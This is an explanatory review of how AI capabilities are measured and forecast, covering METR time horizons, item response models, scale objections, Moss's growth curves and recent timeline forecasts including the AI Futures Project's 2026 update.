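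CWE-bench illustrates the opposite risk, mistaking noise for separate abilities. Its leading agent varies by class of security flaw, but the top four are within three points of each other overall, and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. With 25 tasks, four runs per task and a correlation of 0.67 between runs of the same task, a 65% success rate has a standard error of about eight points, so chance alone would often change which agent leads a class.

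Xie and colleagues propose a compromise in which they estimate a separate ability for each subject and a general ability that points, on average, as nearly as possible in the same direction as the subject abilities. The fit pulls the subject abilities towards the general one, which helps most in subjects with few questions. Every subject counts equally in the general ability, whereas a score fitted to all the questions together would lean towards professional law, which has about 17 times as many questions as college physics.

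A general ability score can also come to measure something different as the tests change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. Lewis suggests that the acceleration, which dates to 2024, may instead reflect a shift in the index towards what the newer systems do best. Many benchmarks introduced since then test multi-step reasoning, which the newer systems are good at, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the new benchmarks could have steeper slopes while the index still measures ability correctly.

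### Whether ability has a natural unit

Lewis argues more broadly that ability scores cannot show how fast ability grows. We can call growth steady or exponential only if equal steps on the scale are equal gains, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius. Calling one agent twice as capable as another also requires a true zero. Test results mostly support only a ranking, which shows that one agent is better than another but not by how much.

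The Rasch model shows how much depends on the scale. If A = e^θ and D = e^b, the model becomes

p/(1 − p) = A/D

If θ rises by 0.7 every year, A roughly doubles every year. Progress is therefore linear in θ and exponential in A, but both scales give the same predictions for every run.

The Rasch model offers a natural unit, because a gain of one unit of θ multiplies the odds of success by e on every task. With unequal slopes, the multiplier differs from task to task and this advantage disappears. Lewis's deeper objection applies even when the slopes are equal. θ measures success on the questions in the test, and equal gains in θ may not be equal gains in mathematics or programming.

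Time horizons have the same ambiguity. Lewis found that the logarithm of an agent's 50% horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks it completes, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points. The same progress therefore looks exponential in hours and roughly linear in percentages. He argues that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, so the exponential trend may come from how people work and not from how AI improves. As an example, he cites METR's finding that its own engineers completed tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than outsiders, which does not mean they are ten times as capable.

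Lewis also shows that if minutes were units of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

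A change of scale can straighten a smooth curve, but it can remove a sudden bend only if the scale itself bends at the same point. Lewis therefore needs a specific cause for the 2024 acceleration in METR's data. He suggests that agents had by then mastered the very short SWAA tasks and could improve further only on HCAST, whose tasks may separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply.

The argument is strong against the claim that "AI ability is growing exponentially", but it does not refute the claim that the 50% horizon doubles every seven months. Lewis grants that minutes have a true zero and real multiples. The horizon claim is also about which tasks agents complete, so its truth does not depend on the scale we choose for ability. Kwa and colleagues introduced the horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Someone with a four-hour job can make some use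 of a four-hour horizon, but can learn nothing about that job from an index score of 166.

Human time is also measured separately from the agents' results, so adding a new agent does not change the unit. If the people timed had all been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

These advantages depend on human time predicting difficulty, which it does unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that show where the relation holds, especially as suites add longer tasks.

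A horizon also does not convert directly into usefulness. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies estimated AI's effect on software engineers' productivity at between −20% and +20%. He considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress. They do not measure ability either, but people already know why they would care if unemployment doubled.

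## How the assumptions change capability forecasts

To forecast from time horizons, researchers plot each agent's horizon against its release date, draw a trend line and extend it until it reaches a chosen horizon, such as a month of human work. A wrong assumption can make every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, which shifts the whole line up or down. It can also make the line too steep or too shallow, so the error grows the further the line is extended.

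### Errors that shift every horizon equally

Let H be the longest horizon today and D the doubling time in months. The longest horizon m months from now is H × 2^(m/D), so it reaches a threshold X after

m = D × log₂(X/H)

If all horizons are really shorter by a factor F, H becomes H/F and the wait grows by

delay = D × log₂ F

The delay does not depend on the threshold, so it is the same for a horizon of one month as for one of 100 years. With Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of two delays the forecast by 4.3 months and a factor of ten delays it by about 14 months.

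Moss's forecasts follow this rule. In Moss's model, Claude Opus 4.5 has a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about five minutes. These differ by a factor of 22, or 4.46 doublings, so the delay should be about 19 months. In Moss's forecast with steady growth, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 and the marginal one does so 20 months later, in October 2030. The gap is also 20 months for a horizon of 125 years.

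The match supports the arithmetic but not the factor of 22. Moss's spread in difficulty can produce a factor of at most 3.7, which gives a delay of about eight months.

The next table applies the rule to other factors from earlier sections, including those that ErnestScribbler and Barry's analysis for METR estimated.

| Change | Effect on horizons | Effect on the forecast at 4.3 months per doubling |
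|---|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 times longer | 1.5 to 2.4 months earlier |
| Correcting for noisy human times, as for Opus 4.6 | 1.56 times shorter | 2.8 months later |
| Human testers all unusually fast or slow | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months earlier or later |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, slope 0.84 | 5.2 times shorter | 10 months later |
| Moss's marginal rate instead of the typical one | 22 times shorter | 19 months later |

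### Errors that change the growth rate

ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even where the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change still matters for distant thresholds. Going from a horizon of five hours to one of 125 years of work takes 15.6 doublings, or 67 months at Moss's rate. A 10% longer doubling time would delay that date by almost seven months, which is more than the delay from a 2.3-fold change in the horizon.

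Some of the corrections in the table also change the growth rate, because they affect some agents more than others. Barry's correction for noisy human times, for example, hardly changed the 50% horizons of agents before Opus 4.5. Suppose horizons rose from ten minutes to eight hours in two years, a doubling time of 4.3 months, and only the last agent's horizon is too long, by a factor of 1.56. A line through the first point and the corrected last point has a doubling time of 4.9 months. This line reaches a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) 5.6 months later than the original line, which is twice the delay in the table. It reaches 125 years of work almost a year later than the original.

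Errors in human times can have the same effect if they grow with task length. Kwa argues in a note for METR that these errors matter little over the whole trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks took people only half the recorded time, and the error shrank evenly to zero for the shortest tasks, the tasks would span 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3, and the doubling time would be 8% longer.

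But if the error grew from nothing at two hours to a factor of two at 16 hours, only two of the three recorded doublings would be real, and progress over that stretch would be a third slower than it looked. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that errors of this kind in the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make those tasks look too short. This can't be tested with METR's public data.

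A different definition of the horizon can change the growth rate much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the longest tasks at which an agent is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8. If agents have horizon h₁ and slope β₁, and people have h₂ and β₂, the two logistic curves cross at

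ln t = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂)/(β₁ − β₂)

With fixed slopes, each doubling of h₁ adds β₁/(β₁ − β₂) doublings to t. If the human slope is 72% of the agents' slope, that is about 3.6 doublings, so t doubles every 1.9 months when h₁ doubles every 6.8. The post suggests that agents will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. That forecast uses the human success rates without adjustment, and Kwa notes that METR's testers often failed for irrelevant reasons.

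The forecast also depends on the period used to estimate the doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives four months for 2024 and 2025 together and three for 2025 alone. Going from a horizon of five hours to one month of work takes 5.1 doublings, which is 35 months at the long-run rate of seven months per doubling, 20 months at four and 15 at three.

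### Moss's growth curves

Moss fitted the item response model with four curves for how ability grows with release date. In the linear version, ability rises at a constant rate, which makes horizons grow exponentially because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. In the quadratic version, the rise in ability can speed up. In the power-law version, it can speed up or slow down, and in the saturating version, ability has a ceiling.

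All four versions fit past results about equally well. Moss scored each one by adding up the log probabilities it gave to results left out of the fit, and the totals differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts differ far more. The table gives each version's average forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon and a 125-year horizon, which Moss uses as a possible threshold for AI that can automate coding.

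| Threshold | Growth of ability | 50% horizon | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Linear | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 |
| One month | Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| One month | Power-law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| 125 years | Linear | Jul 2032 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| 125 years | Quadratic | Dec 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
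| 125 years | Power-law | Jun 2030 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

The saturating version is missing because it almost never reaches either threshold.

For the 125-year threshold, the choice of growth curve affects the forecast date more than the definition of 80% success does. Switching from linear to quadratic growth brings the date forward by 34 months for the typical rate and 44 months for the marginal rate. Switching from the typical rate to the marginal rate delays it by 10 to 20 months. For the one-month threshold, the two choices matter about equally.

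The choice between the typical and the marginal horizon also matters less when growth is faster. The two are 4.46 doublings apart, which takes 20 months in the linear forecast but only 10 or 11 in the quadratic one, because horizons in the quadratic forecast by then double in less than two and a half months.

Each uncertainty interval assumes a particular growth curve and leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right. The 95% interval for when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with linear growth and from July 2028 to March 2032 with quadratic growth, so the two overlap by only nine months. Moss considers even these intervals too narrow, because the model treats human task times as exact. A horizon of 125 years is also more than 8,000 times as long as the longest task in METR's suite.

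### Whether growth is faster than exponential

A small steady change in the doubling time is nearly invisible in past data but has a large effect on long forecasts. Suppose each doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

With D = 4.3 and q = 0.95, six doublings take 23 months. During that time, the curve stays within about 17% of a straight line on the logarithmic scale, while the error in a single agent's horizon is often a factor of two. Yet the 15.6 doublings from five hours to 125 years take 47 months, compared with 67 if q is 1 and 98 if q is 1.05. If q is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only D/(1 − q) months, which is 86 months for q = 0.95.

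The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter of this kind. According to Kwa's note, changing its value can move the forecast arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating that value.

One argument for q below 1 is that an AI system with all human abilities would have an infinite horizon, so horizon growth would eventually have to outrun any exponential. Kwa calls this a good argument, but it does not fit METR's definition well. METR counts absolute success, and people also fail at long tasks, so a system as reliable as people would have the same finite horizon as they do. An infinite 50% horizon requires a success rate above 50% at every task length. Matching people at every length would be enough under the definition that compares agents with people.

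Cotra's more concrete reason is that most projects that take months can be split among several people, while a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project while others did the parts, and they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

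On its page of current figures, METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. As projects get longer, more of them may be bundles of shorter tasks, and it becomes less clear how to measure the human time they take. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the calendar time a large team would need.

The recent speed-up is weaker evidence for lasting acceleration. The *METR Time Horizons* post tentatively attributed it to reinforcement learning, which AI companies scaled up quickly from a small base, and predicted that growth would slow towards one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. A quadratic curve can fit such a temporary speed-up well while it lasts, even though the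 growth rate has changed only once. Moss saw a kink like this in the full data and noted that a single smooth trend fits it poorly.

Part of the jump in early 2026 may also come from METR's curve. A commenter on the post pointed out that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lay close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. The flattening that Barry traced to failures on very easy tasks would produce this pattern.

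METR defends its exponential trend by citing its 2025 paper, where an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That comparison covers 2019 to March 2025, so it rules out those simple alternatives over that period but not a gradual acceleration afterwards. METR also rejects a ceiling because it has seen no slowdown. Moss's power-law fit leans towards acceleration, but when Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity, the data did not change the prior estimate of when it would do so.

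### Horizons at 99% success

Even today's horizon is uncertain for work that needs very high reliability. Ord reports that in Hamilton's analysis, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's logistic curve. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that the data are insufficient to choose between the two curves. By the delay rule, a factor of 20 corresponds to a delay of about a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

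Such a gap is hard to detect. For the example agent with a two-hour horizon, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 differ by at most two percentage points between 15 minutes and four hours, but their 99% horizons are 23 seconds for the logistic and six seconds for the Weibull. This gap is smaller than the one in Ord's comparison because its size depends on the fitted slopes.

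The estimated 99% horizon depends on the curve used. With the same slope but Barry's 99.5% cap on the success rate, it is about ten seconds. If the cap were 99%, agents would have no 99% horizon, because their success rate would stay below 99% on even the shortest tasks.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which requires the slope of the logistic curve, β, to stay stable. The 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β), so a drop in β from 0.8 to 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon by 2.8 doublings, about a year of progress at Moss's rate. The same drop shortens the 80% horizon by only 0.8 doublings.

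Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent that succeeds at 99% of tasks has a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tasks, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks. Repeating them would not help much, since the rare kind of task that an agent fails may not be among them.

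The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In August 2025, Greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year. If they had been right, the longest 50% horizon might already have reached eight hours. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of that. Progress was only slightly faster than the historical rate.

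Five months later, Cotra's forecast erred in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. At a little under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

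The 12-hour estimate alone could not justify so large a revision, because its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a horizon far above Cotra's year-end median. Cotra relied more on the long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved and on cases outside the suite, such as agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler from very precise specifications. Ten more months of growth from 12 hours would give about 32 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, 60 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months, as Moss estimated, and 120 hours if it doubled every three. The revised guess therefore assumes growth close to the fastest of the recent estimates.

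METR's old suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not show whether growth had stalled in 2026. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to build tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities in the update continue to grow exponentially, while judgement lags behind coding. Growth on the checkable tasks therefore did not stall in 2026, but a forecast for those tasks does not cover research work in general.

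Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of this size would delay a forecast by nearly two years if horizons double every 4.3 months. But OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the forecast growth rate wrong as well.

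The comparison mixes different tasks and measures, and an index score has no fixed conversion into hours. Naam addresses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.8, this would make its 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter. That would explain much, but not all, of a 33-fold gap.

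### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast relies much less on time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI reaches this level when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

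Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, then forecast in several ways.

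| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to study) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
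| The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of these methods extends METR's horizon trend directly. Horizons may still affect the last one, because the full model keeps its earlier parameters, and Kwa had found that model's forecasts very sensitive to assumptions about horizon growth. The restriction also leaves few simulations. Even in the project's most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. The predicted date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

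The new methods have problems like those of the time horizon. Extending a trend per point of the Epoch index assumes its points are equally spaced, which is only a convention. The research-taste forecast needs a measure of judgement, the skill that METR's November update found weaker than coding. Several methods also leave out the further acceleration that automated research could bring, so the dates they forecast could be too late.

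That acceleration is now the main argument for growth faster than exponential. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a stronger reason to expect accelerating growth than the slight bend in past horizons, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They can fit another curve to METR's published runs, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.
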